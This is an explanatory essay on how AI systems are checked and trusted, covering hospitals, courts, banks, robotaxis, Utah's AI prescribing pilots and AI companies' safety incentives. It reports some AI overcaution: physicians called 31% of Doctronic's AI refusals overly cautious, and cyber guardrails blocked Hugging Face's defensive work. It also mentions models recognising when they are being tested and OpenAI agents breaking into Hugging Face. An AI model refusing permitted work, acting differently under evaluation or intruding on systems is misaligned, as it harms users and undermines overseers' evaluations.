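On December 2, 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA) warned that AI companies had made discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography in current use. The next day Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told journalists that there had been a new and valid discovery. He would not identify the algorithms and referred questions about who had made the discovery to the NSA, as Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*.

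On December 5, OpenAI and Anthropic (2026) announced in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses while testing unreleased models, and that the American warning referred to these findings. The companies kept the methods secret, so the public has to rely on a British official's word that a discovery is valid and on the companies' word that it is theirs.

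The British agency doesn't depend on either company for money, and it has expert cryptographers. If those cryptographers worked through the mathematics themselves, their confirmation is strong evidence. But Whitehouse did not explain how they had checked it, only that they had learned of it from their American partner through classified channels. If they relied on the NSA's analysis, the two agencies' statements amount to one check rather than two, just as several AI judges with the same blind spots provide fewer independent checks than there are judges.

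Earlier that week, Anthropic had published other research, on a theoretical quantum attack against the newer standards meant to replace today's encryption, and outside cryptographers could check it. ITPro's *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC* reports that Vadim Lyubashevsky of IBM and other reviewers found that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would fall well short of what the attack needs. Anyone who doubts either side can look for a mistake in the argument. The companies have a good reason not to allow the same checks on weaknesses in current systems, since publishing a method could help attackers before organisations have switched to safer systems.

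A company can sometimes prove that it has found a weakness without revealing how the weakness works. If the weakness lets someone read encrypted messages, an outsider could encrypt a random number and challenge the company to recover it. Success would be convincing, but the challenge would reveal which algorithm is affected. The challenge also wouldn't work if the weakness makes an attack easier in theory but the attack still requires far too much computation to carry out.

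### Insurers as checkers

An insurer that misjudges an AI system loses its own money, so it has a better reason to be careful than an auditor who wants to please a client. Munich Re, a large German insurer, has sold cover since 2018 against AI performing worse than promised. In 2025 the Canadian firm Armilla began to offer similar cover through Lloyd's of London. The AI Underwriting Company combines insurance for AI agents with audits against its own standard, AIUC-1. Two of its staff are among Brundage's co-authors.

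Other insurers are becoming less willing to cover AI risks. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. Brundage and colleagues want governments to quickly approve or reject insurers' requests to exclude AI, and to require frontier developers that sell to the state to have explicit cover. The Decoder reports a hope that demand from insurers and business customers could push developers into audits even if the law does not require them.

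Whether an insurer will pay for an audit depends on how many of its customers use the same AI system. Suppose a hospital has a policy that pays up to $10 million, and an audit would lower the yearly chance of a full claim from 2% to 1%. The audit would save the insurer $100,000 a year on average, which is less than the cheapest level 1 audit costs. If ten hospitals with the same policy used the software, the audit would save the insurer $1 million a year on average.

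But a shared system also exposes the insurer to many claims at once. If 100 hospitals use the software and each has a 1% chance per year of a full $10 million claim, the insurer expects to pay $10 million a year. One faulty update could lead all 100 to claim together, for a total of $1 billion. An insurer may refuse that risk even if the software is quite safe, and it can cover a bad system profitably if the price is high enough, so whether a system is insured doesn't show whether it is safe.

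Insurers also care only about harm that leads to a claim. If software misses a tumour, the patient may never learn that it could have been found earlier, and if nobody sues the hospital, the insurer pays nothing.

### Proving which model gave an answer

Even an honest audit doesn't help if the company later runs a different model. It might get a certificate for its best model, then save money by sending some customers' questions to a cheaper one. A cryptographic proof can expose the switch without revealing the model's weights:

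1. The auditor tests the model and publishes a fingerprint of its weights, a short code that in practice nobody can reproduce with different weights.
2. A user sends a question. The company runs the model and writes the whole calculation as a set of equations.
3. The company produces a short proof that weights with the published fingerprint, applied to that question, give that answer.
4. The user's computer checks the proof.

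Checking can be much cheaper than repeating the calculation. AI models spend most of their effort multiplying large tables of numbers, called matrices. Suppose a company claims that *A* × *B* = *C*, where each matrix has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns. Doing the multiplication again in the ordinary way takes a billion small multiplications. The user can instead choose a random list *r* of 1,000 zeros and ones and test whether:

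*A* × (*B* × *r*) = *C* × *r*

This takes only about three million. If *C* is wrong, each test misses the mistake at most half the time, so the chance that 20 tests with new random lists all miss it is below one in a million. The company must commit to *C* before it learns which lists the user will choose. Otherwise, it could invent a wrong answer that passes. Proofs about AI models use similar random checks, with extra mathematics to keep the weights hidden.

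Producing the proof is the slowest step. In *zkLLM*, Sun, Li and Zhang (2024) needed almost 15 minutes to prove that a language model with 13 billion parameters had run correctly, although the proof was smaller than a typical photograph. Few users would wait that long for an ordinary answer, but an auditor could demand proofs for a random sample of answers.

Hardware attestation is faster. The manufacturer puts a secret key inside the chip. When the company loads a model, the chip calculates the fingerprint of the model and its software. It then signs the fingerprint together with a random number the user has just sent, so the company can't reuse an old report. The user checks the signature with the manufacturer's public key and compares the fingerprint with the auditor's. A second key, which exists only inside the protected part of the chip, signs the answers.

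The user then has to trust the manufacturer and the chip's defences. In 2025, researchers used equipment that cost less than $1,000 to extract such keys from machines with Intel and AMD processors, in an attack they called TEE.fail. They needed physical access to the machines, which a company running its own computers always has. Brundage and colleagues therefore include inspections and destructive tests of sample chips at level 4. They also report that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried secure Nvidia hardware for evaluations that keep each side's secrets, but only with small systems that no customers use.

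Both methods can show that a particular model produced an answer, but not that the answer is right. If the software finds no tumour, the patient can use a proof to confirm that the certified version read the scan, but he still won't know from it whether he has a tumour, whether the hospital submitted the right scan or whether the auditor tested the software properly.

The methods also depend on cryptography, which may have flaws. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues listed unknown weaknesses in long-used algorithms among the few things that even a level 4 audit could not detect. By December Anthropic and OpenAI had found weaknesses in algorithms that protect the internet. The companies say the newer post-quantum standards are unaffected, but a user whose chip signs its reports with an older algorithm can't yet tell whether those signatures are still safe.

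## How do hospitals, courts, banks and robotaxi operators decide to rely on AI?

Organisations often start using high-stakes AI because it is convenient and the rules allow it, and they don't always stop when someone finds a serious fault. In medicine, law, banking and driving, public trust has mattered less than regulators, who decide whether a company can start or keep operating.

### Hospitals that used a sepsis model before testing it

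Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that can damage organs, and patients are more likely to die if treatment starts late. In 2018 Epic Systems, which supplies patient-record software to a large share of American hospitals, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it for reasons that had little to do with its accuracy. Federal agencies judge hospitals on their sepsis rates, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, and the hospitals already used Epic's software. In a national survey that Paige Nong and colleagues published in 2025, 79% of American hospitals with predictive models got them from the supplier of their record system, and only 61% had tested their models' accuracy on their own patients.

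A common measure for such models is the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a patient who develops sepsis gets a higher score than one who doesn't. Random scores would give an AUC of 0.5, and perfect scores would give 1. Epic reported 0.76 to 0.83 for its model. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) reported 0.63 across 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan.

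The model raised an alert for nearly one patient in five, and only 12% of those patients had sepsis. Sepsis occurred in 7% of stays, or about 70 in every 1,000. Over 1,000 stays, the model would raise fewer than 200 alerts, and at most 24 would be correct. It therefore missed about two-thirds of the cases, and doctors and nurses had to look at eight patients for each case it found.

Epic's figures were real, but a hospital that read and believed its information sheet could still have bought a poor model. Epic counted patients as having sepsis if the hospital billed for it, and dated the onset to when a clinician acted, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the government's and left out scores that came after a clinician had stepped in. A model that gives a patient a high score after a doctor has ordered antibiotics can look accurate without giving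 the doctor any new information. Karandeep Singh, who led the work, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but that its definition of sepsis was imprecise and not clinically meaningful.

### What changed after the failed test

Epic released a second version in 2022 that hospitals can train on their own patients' records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, compared the two versions across 227,091 patient visits at four American health systems. They set each model's alert threshold to catch 60% of sepsis cases:

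| | First version | Second version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AUC, lowest to highest site | 0.65 to 0.84 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 7% to 14% | 13% to 26% |
| Organisations using it, May 2025 | 125 | 78 |
| Organisations using it, August 2025 | More than 100 | 95 |

The bad result in the Michigan test did not end use of the model, though it may have helped to produce a better one. Four years later, more organisations were still using the first version than the second, according to user counts from Epic. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) gives the counts for May. All four health systems had used the first version for live alerts until they switched, at different times between August 2023 and November 2024. Michigan switched last. Wong and colleagues explain that they couldn't test both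 versions silently because the hospitals depended on the alerts to care for patients.

Epic's own figures for the second version, 0.83 to 0.86, held up much better. But all four health systems had first trained it on local data, so the study can't show how well the model works without that step. The alert threshold needed to catch 60% of cases also varied widely. It was a score of 14 at Michigan but 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. And about 30% of Michigan's sepsis patients met the criteria for sepsis within an hour, before a blood count was available, and the model gives no reliable score at that point.

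Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts, tested the second version before deciding whether to use it. For almost six months in 2024, it ran the model on 198,494 visits without showing clinicians the scores. Dutta and colleagues found an AUC of 0.89 under one common definition of sepsis and 0.85 under another. At a threshold that caught 82% of cases, staff would have had to assess about nine patients to find one with sepsis. The AUC fell to 0.75 when the researchers counted only scores from before a doctor had ordered a lactic acid test, a sign that the doctor already suspects sepsis. The scores were therefore less accurate before doctors showed this sign of suspicion, when alerts would be most useful. A small hospital might need years to collect this much data, so it would have to rely on results from a larger hospital whose patients may differ from its own.

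Researchers at Northwell Health, a New York hospital group, pooled 22 outside tests of Epic's prediction tools. According to TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, the tools' average performance was consistently below Epic's figures, and the sepsis model's AUC was 0.65. Epic replied that most of the studies had tested its older models. That is a fair point about the product, but it doesn't help patients in hospitals that still use those models. None of the studies shows whether the older or newer models save lives.

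### Clearance and payment

American hospitals used Epic's model without clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices but does not regulate some software that advises clinicians. By 2025, the FDA had authorised more than 1,000 AI devices. For most of these, the maker had to show that the device was substantially equivalent to one already on sale, which is easier than showing that patients do better with it.

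A hospital can use a device once it is cleared, but still needs a way to pay for it. In 2020 Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, agreed to pay hospitals up to $1,040 per patient for software from the company Viz.ai that detects strokes on scans. Few AI products had such support. Kevin Wu and colleagues examined American insurance claims from 2018 to mid-2023 and found that assessing coronary arteries and detecting diabetic eye disease accounted for most of the AI that doctors billed for. Claims don't include software that hospitals pay for themselves, such as the sepsis model, so they don't measure how much AI hospitals used in total.

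### Utah's exchange of checking for a track record

In October 2026 Nolla Health, a New York company, began prescribing acne treatments to patients in Utah with an AI that examines photographs of their faces. Utah suspended its rule that only a licensed clinician can write a prescription. The AI can choose from eight creams and gels, and it must refer severe cases and pregnant patients to a clinician. According to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026), physicians check less of its work as the number of patients grows:

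| Patients | Physicians' checks | If nobody finds a serious error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First 100 | Approve every prescription before it goes out | The rate is probably below 3% |
| Next 400 | Review every prescription weekly, after it goes out | The rate is probably below 0.6% |
| All later patients | Review at least 10% of prescriptions once a month | Depends on the number reviewed |

The last column is based on the chance of seeing no serious errors among *n* patients, which is (1 − *p*)ⁿ if each patient has a chance *p* of one. At a 3% error rate, 100 patients would all avoid serious error only about 5% of the time. By the same 5% standard, 500 patients without a serious error would rule out rates above about 0.6%. The calculation assumes that physicians would notice every error and that later patients resemble earlier ones.

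The checks also change in purpose. A review before the prescription goes out can protect that patient, but a weekly review can correct a mistake only after treatment has begun. In the last stage, up to nine in ten patients get no review and rely on the AI's record with earlier patients. If the AI made ten serious errors in 1,000 prescriptions in a month, a random tenth of the prescriptions would include none of those errors about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰).

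This is probably a sensible trade-off for acne cream, since the most likely harm is dry or peeling skin. It also lets Nolla charge about $5 a month, when a dermatologist's visit costs $150 to $300, because paying a physician to approve every prescription would use up much of the saving. Under the rules in the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a pilot of this kind can move to the second stage only if physicians agree with at least 95% of the AI's decisions and the AI has made every mandatory referral. The pilot returns to full review after a severe injury or critical failure.

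### A doctor's agreement is an imperfect test

Utah's first such pilot has moved more slowly. Doctronic's AI renews existing prescriptions for about 190 drugs. The company had told regulators that the AI matched physicians' treatment plans in 99.2% of 500 urgent care cases, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*. In the pilot's first five months, physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals the AI recommended. When the first physician hesitated, a second reviewed the case, and at least one of the two approved 97% of the renewals. Renewing prescriptions is a different task from planning urgent care treatment, so the 91% figure does not show that the 99.2% figure was false.

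These percentages depend heavily on the counting rules. Legion Health, which has a similar arrangement for psychiatric drugs, needs more than 98% agreement in its first 250 cases and more than 99% in the next 1,000, according to the Utah Office of AI Policy. Doctronic would miss the 98% target under either counting rule.

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the reviewing physicians also worked for Doctronic, though the state has started an independent review. When a company pays the people who check it, the payment can bias them, as it did the pollution auditors in Gujarat. Even an honest reviewer who sees the AI's answer first may accept it too easily, as many radiologists did with false suggestions about mammograms. The physicians also called 31% of the AI's refusals overly cautious, and Doctronic said it could fix this by tuning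 the system to approve more. That could make the system agree with its reviewers more often without making it safer.

In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot, which they had learned of only after it began. The state refused because a physician was still approving every renewal, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026). Physician approval was a good reason to let the test continue, but it doesn't show whether the AI would be safe alone. After about three months, the state had received no reports of serious harm but had no robust evidence of benefit, according to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Physicians were still approving every renewal after seven months. The board later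 got a say in Nolla's pilot and chose a physician to oversee the reviews.

It is less clear who pays when the AI is wrong. Every prescription carries a physician's name, companies must have insurance or set aside their own money, and patients can still sue. But Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, told Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts have not settled whether the company behind the AI bears the responsibility a prescribing doctor normally would.

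Patients may not need much trust in AI to use these services. Only 15% of 10,035 Americans surveyed in 2024 would trust an AI's diagnosis at least as much as a professional's, according to The ASCO Post's *Survey Finds Most People Trust AI Less Than Physicians*. Yet Doctronic's co-founder describes repeat use as "off the charts", though he gave no figures. Renewing a familiar drug for $4 requires much less trust than accepting a diagnosis, and the people who signed up may have been those who already trusted AI.

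### Lawyers who don't look up their cases

Looking up a court case takes a minute or two, yet lawyers keep citing cases that AI has invented. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 lawsuit in New York, two lawyers filed a brief citing several decisions that ChatGPT had made up. One of them had tried to check by asking ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and it said they were. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000.

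Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions about such filings. By November 2025 it contained more than 500, and Charlotin was finding several new ones a day, whereas earlier that year he had found a few each month. Many came from people who had no lawyer. Penalties have also grown. In September 2025 a California appeal court fined a lawyer $10,000 for a brief in which 21 of 23 quotations were fabricated. The court refused to award costs to the other side, partly because the opposing lawyers hadn't noticed the fabrications either.

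Cao (2026), in *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection*, argues that sanctions keep checking alive in law. In Cao's model, people check when:

*g* × Δ*q* ≥ *c*

Here *g* is how reliably a check tells good work from bad, Δ*q* is how much is at stake in telling them apart, and *c* is the cost of the check. Fines and lost reputations raise Δ*q*, so lawyers have reason to check even when it is expensive. Cao contrasts this with academic reviewing, where investigators examined 300 papers from one conference and found at least 50 with fabricated citations that three to five expert reviewers had missed.

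Fines get lawyers to check AI output only if they expect to be fined. Suppose it takes 20 minutes to look up every case in a brief, at $300 an hour. The check costs $100, so a lawyer who cares only about a $5,000 fine should make it if the chance of being fined is above 2%. Most would probably check if they knew that the AI invents cases and that judges look them up. A lawyer who thinks a chatbot works like a search engine will put the chance close to zero, so doubling the fine would do little to make him check. The lawyer in *Mata* relied on ChatGPT because he wrongly trusted it. He said he hadn't known that it could make up cases.

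Cao gives no figures for how many lawyers check, and the database can't supply them because it counts only failures, not accurate AI-assisted briefs. A few hundred bad filings among millions could mean that nearly everyone checks. In July 2025, however, a federal judge in Alabama removed three lawyers from a case, reasoning that if fines and embarrassment deterred people, courts would not have so many examples to cite.

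Some judges have ordered lawyers to declare their use of AI. A federal appeals court in New Orleans considered a similar rule and dropped it in 2024, after lawyers objected that existing rules already made them responsible for what they file. Courts have generally punished the failure to check rather than the use of AI, so firms can keep using it. The mistakes may also hurt clients, if a judge throws out their brief or stops believing their lawyer.

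### Banks and the people paid to doubt a model

Banks use models to decide who gets a loan and which payments look like money laundering. From 2011, American regulators expected banks to subject these models to "effective challenge", a critical review by people who understood the model, had no stake in its approval and had enough authority to get it changed. This process did not require anyone to trust the model or its builders. Reviewers of a credit model, for example, might question its assumptions and compare its predictions with the loans that customers later failed to repay.

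The regulators replaced that guidance on April 17, 2026. In *Model Risk Management* (2026), the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, still describes testing, validation and monitoring as good practice, including for models banks buy from others. But it expects the new guidance to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it won't criticise a bank for not following it. The regulators also withdrew older documents on credit scoring and money-laundering models. Banks and their suppliers had relied heavily on the previous framework, according to a summary by the law firm Orrick, *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026).

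The new guidance leaves out generative AI and AI agents because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". Banks therefore have guidance on how to test a simple statistical formula that estimates whether a customer will repay, but not on how to test a language model that reads the application. Regulators plan to ask for comments on how banks use AI. An article in American Banker criticizes the fact that banks must work out the risks themselves in the meantime. It cites a report that standard insurance leaves large gaps and that American lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025, though from a low base, since few people used generative AI in 2021.

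Rules like these affect which models a bank uses by changing what each model costs. Suppose a complex credit model would save a bank $300,000 a year in bad loans compared with a simple one, but cost $350,000 a year more to validate. A bank that must validate it properly will keep the simple model. If the bank can do a cheaper review without criticism, it may switch. American lenders also have to give rejected applicants the main reasons for the decision, which favours models whose decisions the bank can explain. The new guidance is only months old, so it is too early to know whether banks have changed their models or kept their old procedures.

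A bank has its own reasons to check whether its model approves people who will default, because each default loses it money and shows that the model was wrong. But if the bank refuses someone who would have repaid, that person bears most of the loss and the bank never finds out. Judges similarly can't see what the defendants they detain would have done if released. Independent reviewers can look for wrongful refusals, for example by approving a small random sample of rejected applicants, but a bank concerned only with its own losses has little reason to pay for this.

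### Waymo's passengers and the public's fears

Robotaxi passengers can't inspect the software that drives them. In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles decides whether a company can run driverless cars, and the Public Utilities Commission decides whether it can carry paying passengers. Federal rules require operators to report crashes.

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, also publishes crash data. In 2024 its researchers and the insurer Swiss Re compared liability claims over 25.3 million driverless miles with claims against human drivers in the same areas. Waymo had nine property damage claims, 88% fewer than the roughly 78 expected for human drivers over the same distance, and two injury claims, 92% fewer than the roughly 26 expected. Both differences are much too large to be luck.

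Waymo employees co-wrote the study, but a company can less easily play down insurance claims than its own list of incidents, because the people making the claims want money. Swiss Re also has a commercial reason to get such figures right. We can't learn much about deaths from the study, however. Human driving in the US results in a little over one death per 100 million miles, so we would expect only about 0.3 deaths over the distance studied even if Waymo drove no better than people.

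In a survey by the American Automobile Association in early 2025, 13% of drivers said they would trust a self-driving vehicle enough to ride in it, and about six in ten said they were afraid to. Yet Waymo's paid rides rose from about 50,000 a week in May 2024 to 250,000 a week in April 2025.

Waymo's passengers may have come mostly from the minority who trusted it, so its growth isn't strong evidence against the idea that trust drives adoption. The United States has more than 230 million licensed drivers, and 13% of them is about 30 million people, many times more than Waymo needed to fill its cars. The figures do show that a company can grow quickly without gaining the average person's trust, as long as regulators let it operate and nobody has to ride. Pedestrians and other drivers can't choose whether to share the road with its cars, and their safety depends on the permits regulators issue.

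### How Cruise lost its permits

Cruise, a rival that General Motors controlled, was also carrying paying passengers in San Francisco in 2023. On October 2 a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over.

The Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24. It said the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented information about their safety. According to the department, Cruise had shown officials video of the collision but not of the dragging, which they learned about from another agency. A law firm that Cruise hired found that employees had meant to play the full video but that a poor internet connection had interfered. It also found that they hadn't told officials what they might have missed. The firm blamed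 bad judgement and a hostile attitude to regulators. In 2024 Cruise admitted submitting a false report to federal investigators and agreed to pay $500,000.

Cruise stopped driverless operations across the country within days of the suspension. General Motors gave up on the robotaxi business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion, and cited the time and money it would still take to compete.

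Waymo has made serious mistakes too. In December 2025 it recalled its software because its cars had repeatedly passed stopped school buses, but it kept operating during the update. Honesty is probably not the only reason for the difference, since Cruise's crash left a woman badly injured and Waymo had a longer safety record. But regulators depend on operators for much of what they know about a crash. Once they doubted what Cruise told them, they had much less reason to trust its other safety data.

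### Whose trust mattered

The same questions have different answers in each field:

| | Who decides | What they check | Who bears the errors | What kept or ended use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sepsis alerts | Hospital managers | Accuracy on local patients, in some hospitals | Patients, and staff who answer false alarms | Convenience kept the first version in use despite poor results |
| Utah prescriptions | State officials | Physicians' agreement with the AI | Patients; insurers and physicians if patients sue | Human review kept Doctronic's pilot going |
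| Legal research | Lawyers and their firms | Citations, if the lawyer bothers | Lawyers and clients | Time savings; courts punish careless use without banning AI |
| Bank models | Banks, under supervision | Assumptions and past predictions | Banks for bad loans; applicants for wrongful refusals | Validation costs, and lower losses |
| Robotaxis | State regulators | Crashes and what operators report | Operators, passengers and other road users | Permits, then money, ended Cruise |

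Trust is easiest to see in regulators' decisions. Utah's officials become willing to leave prescriptions unchecked after physicians have checked enough earlier ones, which is how checking would build trust if claim 2 is right. California's officials withdrew their permission from Cruise partly because they could no longer trust what the company told them. The lawyer in *Mata* also acted on trust, but the tool was unreliable. Hospitals with Epic's first model may have trusted it at the start. By 2025 they had public evidence against it, but more than 100 organisations still hadn't replaced it.

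Checking therefore had the most effect when the person who saw the result could stop the AI and had a reason to do so. The researchers who exposed the sepsis model's weakness could only publish their findings. A judge who finds an invented case can quickly punish the lawyer who cited it, but has no power over lawyers who haven't been caught.

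## Does the need to be trusted push AI companies towards safety?

Customers reward AI companies for safeguards that protect customers. They have less reason to pay for safeguards that protect other people, and in 2026 some customers objected to one such safeguard. Anthropic's revenue kept growing after that year's public failures, though no published figures isolate how customers reacted to those failures.

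### The race to the top

Anthropic makes the most explicit version of claim 3. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) explains that the company's founders wanted to show that a company could build AI carefully and still succeed commercially, so that developers would compete on safety in a "race to the top". Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, told a Stanford audience that most businesses don't want unsafe models and that it is "really good for business to be safe" (The Stanford Daily, *Anthropic co-founder Daniela Amodei urges students to combine innovation with responsibility*, 2026). WIRED's *Anthropic's Daniela Amodei Believes the Market Will Reward Safe AI* likens the company's reports on its models' failures to car crash tests, which reassure buyers and pressure other manufacturers.

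A bank loses money if its AI gives staff false figures or leaks customers' records, so it will pay more for a model that does neither. The developer with the safest model wins the bank's business and can spend some of the income on safety research, and its rivals have to catch up or lose customers. Gomez reports in *Anthropic CEO sells investors on safety, 'no jerks' culture* that Dario Amodei told investors Anthropic chose to sell to businesses because this was "synergistic with our focus on safety". Amodei argues that companies that rely on advertising instead have a reason to make their chatbots addictive.

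Amodei's main example of how the race works in practice, though, is hiring. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he recalls asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had made them choose Anthropic. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in that practice. He adds that customers "sometimes" have a similar effect.

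Recruits may well be better than customers at pushing AI companies towards safety, because an AI researcher can judge a developer's practices and a hospital usually can't. But people who want a job at Anthropic have a reason to praise its safety work. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, worries that rivals could get a false impression of how much recruits care about safety. He also objects that a company has to build very capable AI to lead this race, which encourages others to build it faster too.

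Rivals have copied some of Anthropic's practices. In 2023 Anthropic promised not to release models above certain capability levels until it had strong enough safety measures, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind later published similar policies, according to TIME's *Inside Anthropic*. In September 2026 Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators the kind of access that METR received the next month. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded that his company would do the same. The companies clearly watch one another, but neither case shows that customers influenced their decisions.

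### What business customers say and do

Businesses say they care about safety problems that hurt them as buyers. Futurum Group's *Will Anthropic's Draft S-1 Ignite a New Phase* reports a survey of 820 decision-makers in the first half of 2026. In it, 55% named reliability and hallucinations (false statements that an AI presents as fact) as a top obstacle to adopting generative AI, and 53% named privacy and security.

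Some customers have acted on these concerns. In *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'* (Kahn, 2025), an executive at the software company Salesforce said its clients in finance and health care had pushed it to work more closely with Anthropic because they thought Claude was more secure. Salesforce has invested in Anthropic, so it isn't a neutral source, but independent safety tests supported the clients' view at the time.

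Kahn nevertheless concludes that Claude won business customers largely because it was better at their work, especially programming. The design company Figma chose it for a new product because of the code it wrote. Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, began using it in some of its office software because it handled spreadsheets and presentations better. One of Anthropic's sales executives said customers trust Claude "to just work", meaning that it follows instructions and rarely makes things up. This reliability overlaps with safety, but a model that follows instructions well is also more useful to a criminal, unless the developer has trained it to refuse.

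Anthropic's sales show that a company with a reputation for caution can still grow. Its revenue reached $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, up from $787 million a year earlier. Nearly 12,000 organisations were spending at least $100,000 a year with the company, compared with fewer than 1,000 the year before, according to CNA's *Anthropic points to AI dangers, soaring sales in IPO filing*. The models also improved a lot over that year, so we can't tell from these figures how many of the customers came for safety.

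### How much harm a company will pay to prevent

Losing customers can push a company towards safety only if customers can see which developer is safer, blame the right one when something goes wrong, and switch to another. They must also bear the harm themselves, or care about the people who do.

Suppose a safety measure would cut a developer's yearly chance of a serious failure by one percentage point. A failure would cost the developer $200 million in lost business, but only if customers notice it and blame the right company, which happens 30% of the time. It would also do $1 billion of damage to people who aren't customers. A developer that cares only about profit will pay at most:

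0.01 × 0.3 × $200 million = $0.6 million

The measure prevents much more harm to others:

0.01 × $1 billion = $10 million

If the measure costs $3 million a year, the developer won't buy it, although it would save other people more than three times as much. Even if customers noticed every failure and always blamed the right company, the developer would pay at most $2 million. If customers blamed it for only 30% of its failures, each of those would have to cost it about $3.3 billion in business before it would pay the full $10 million.

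Real customers often can't see which developer is safer. The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* reports that Anthropic warned in its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the American public, that some of a model's abilities may come to light only after release. Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* reports that Anthropic also admitted, in an earlier draft, that models may recognise when it is testing them, which limits how well it can judge their safety. Buyers can hardly compare developers on safety when the developers themselves struggle to measure it. Outside audits could help if the auditors are strict and have enough access.

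Blame can also spread to companies that did nothing wrong. Anthropic told investors that a serious incident at any leading AI developer could damage the whole industry's reputation, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. If the $200 million loss in the example fell equally on five developers, the one responsible would lose only $40 million, and the most it would pay for the measure would drop to $0.12 million. Each developer would then have more reason to care about its rivals' safety, and less reason to improve its own, than if the whole loss fell on the developer responsible.

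Switching seems to be the easiest condition to meet. Two customers provided nearly a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in 2025 and had no long-term contracts, according to Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). The New Republic reports that its two largest customers are widely thought to be SpaceX and Microsoft, which have their own AI experts and can probably judge a model better than most buyers. But customers can leave over a safeguard they dislike just as easily as over a safety failure.

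### Safeguards that customers disliked

In June 2026 Anthropic announced that it would keep the prompts and responses from its most powerful models, Mythos and Fable, for 30 days to detect new kinds of cyberattack. Many business customers were used to suppliers that kept nothing. Anthropic predicted the policy would be unpopular and pose "real risks to our business success", especially if competitors didn't follow, according to Metz in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*.

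They didn't follow. Customers complained, and in August OpenAI announced its own option to keep no data, according to Engadget's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*. In November Anthropic began to introduce a system in which customers still have to keep the data for 30 days, but store it themselves and hold the encryption keys. Anthropic's software periodically scans the data for signs of an attack and alerts both the customer and Anthropic if it finds any, but Anthropic can't read the conversation.

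This could be a good result. More than 100 customers helped develop the system, which gives them more privacy while still searching for attacks. It should work well when a dishonest employee or an intruder misuses an honest company's account. It looks weaker when the customer is the attacker, because the alert warns the attacker and Anthropic can't examine the evidence.

In the earlier example, a safeguard that drove away $1 million of business a year would leave the developer $0.4 million worse off even if the safeguard were free. The people it protects would still gain $10 million, but they aren't the developer's customers, so they can't pressure it by taking their business elsewhere.

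Customers can have good reasons for disliking a safeguard. When OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face's staff first tried to analyse the attack with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The model's guardrails against cyberattacks could not distinguish the staff's defensive work from an attack, so Anthropic lost the user to a Chinese model, according to CNBC's *New details in the OpenAI Hugging Face hack*.

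Daniela Amodei told WIRED that nobody asks for a less safe product, but the US Department of Defense came close when it wanted Anthropic to lift restrictions on how the military could use its models. When the company refused, the department labelled it a national security risk and barred it as a supplier. Anthropic later warned investors that disputes with the government could give other customers a bad impression of it, according to Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). Officials would presumably deny that they wanted unsafe AI, but a developer that expects to lose sales over its restrictions has a commercial reason to loosen them.

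The safeguards that customers value are mostly the ones that help them:

| Safeguard | Effect on the customer | Who else it protects | Customers' response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fewer false answers | Better work | People affected by that work | A top concern in surveys |
| Resistance to leaks | Secrets stay safe | Clients whose data the customer holds | Finance and health firms asked for Claude |
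| Keeping prompts for 30 days | Less privacy | Victims of cyberattacks | Complaints, then a new system |
| Refusing to help with hacking | Some legitimate work blocked | Victims of cyberattacks | Hugging Face used another model |
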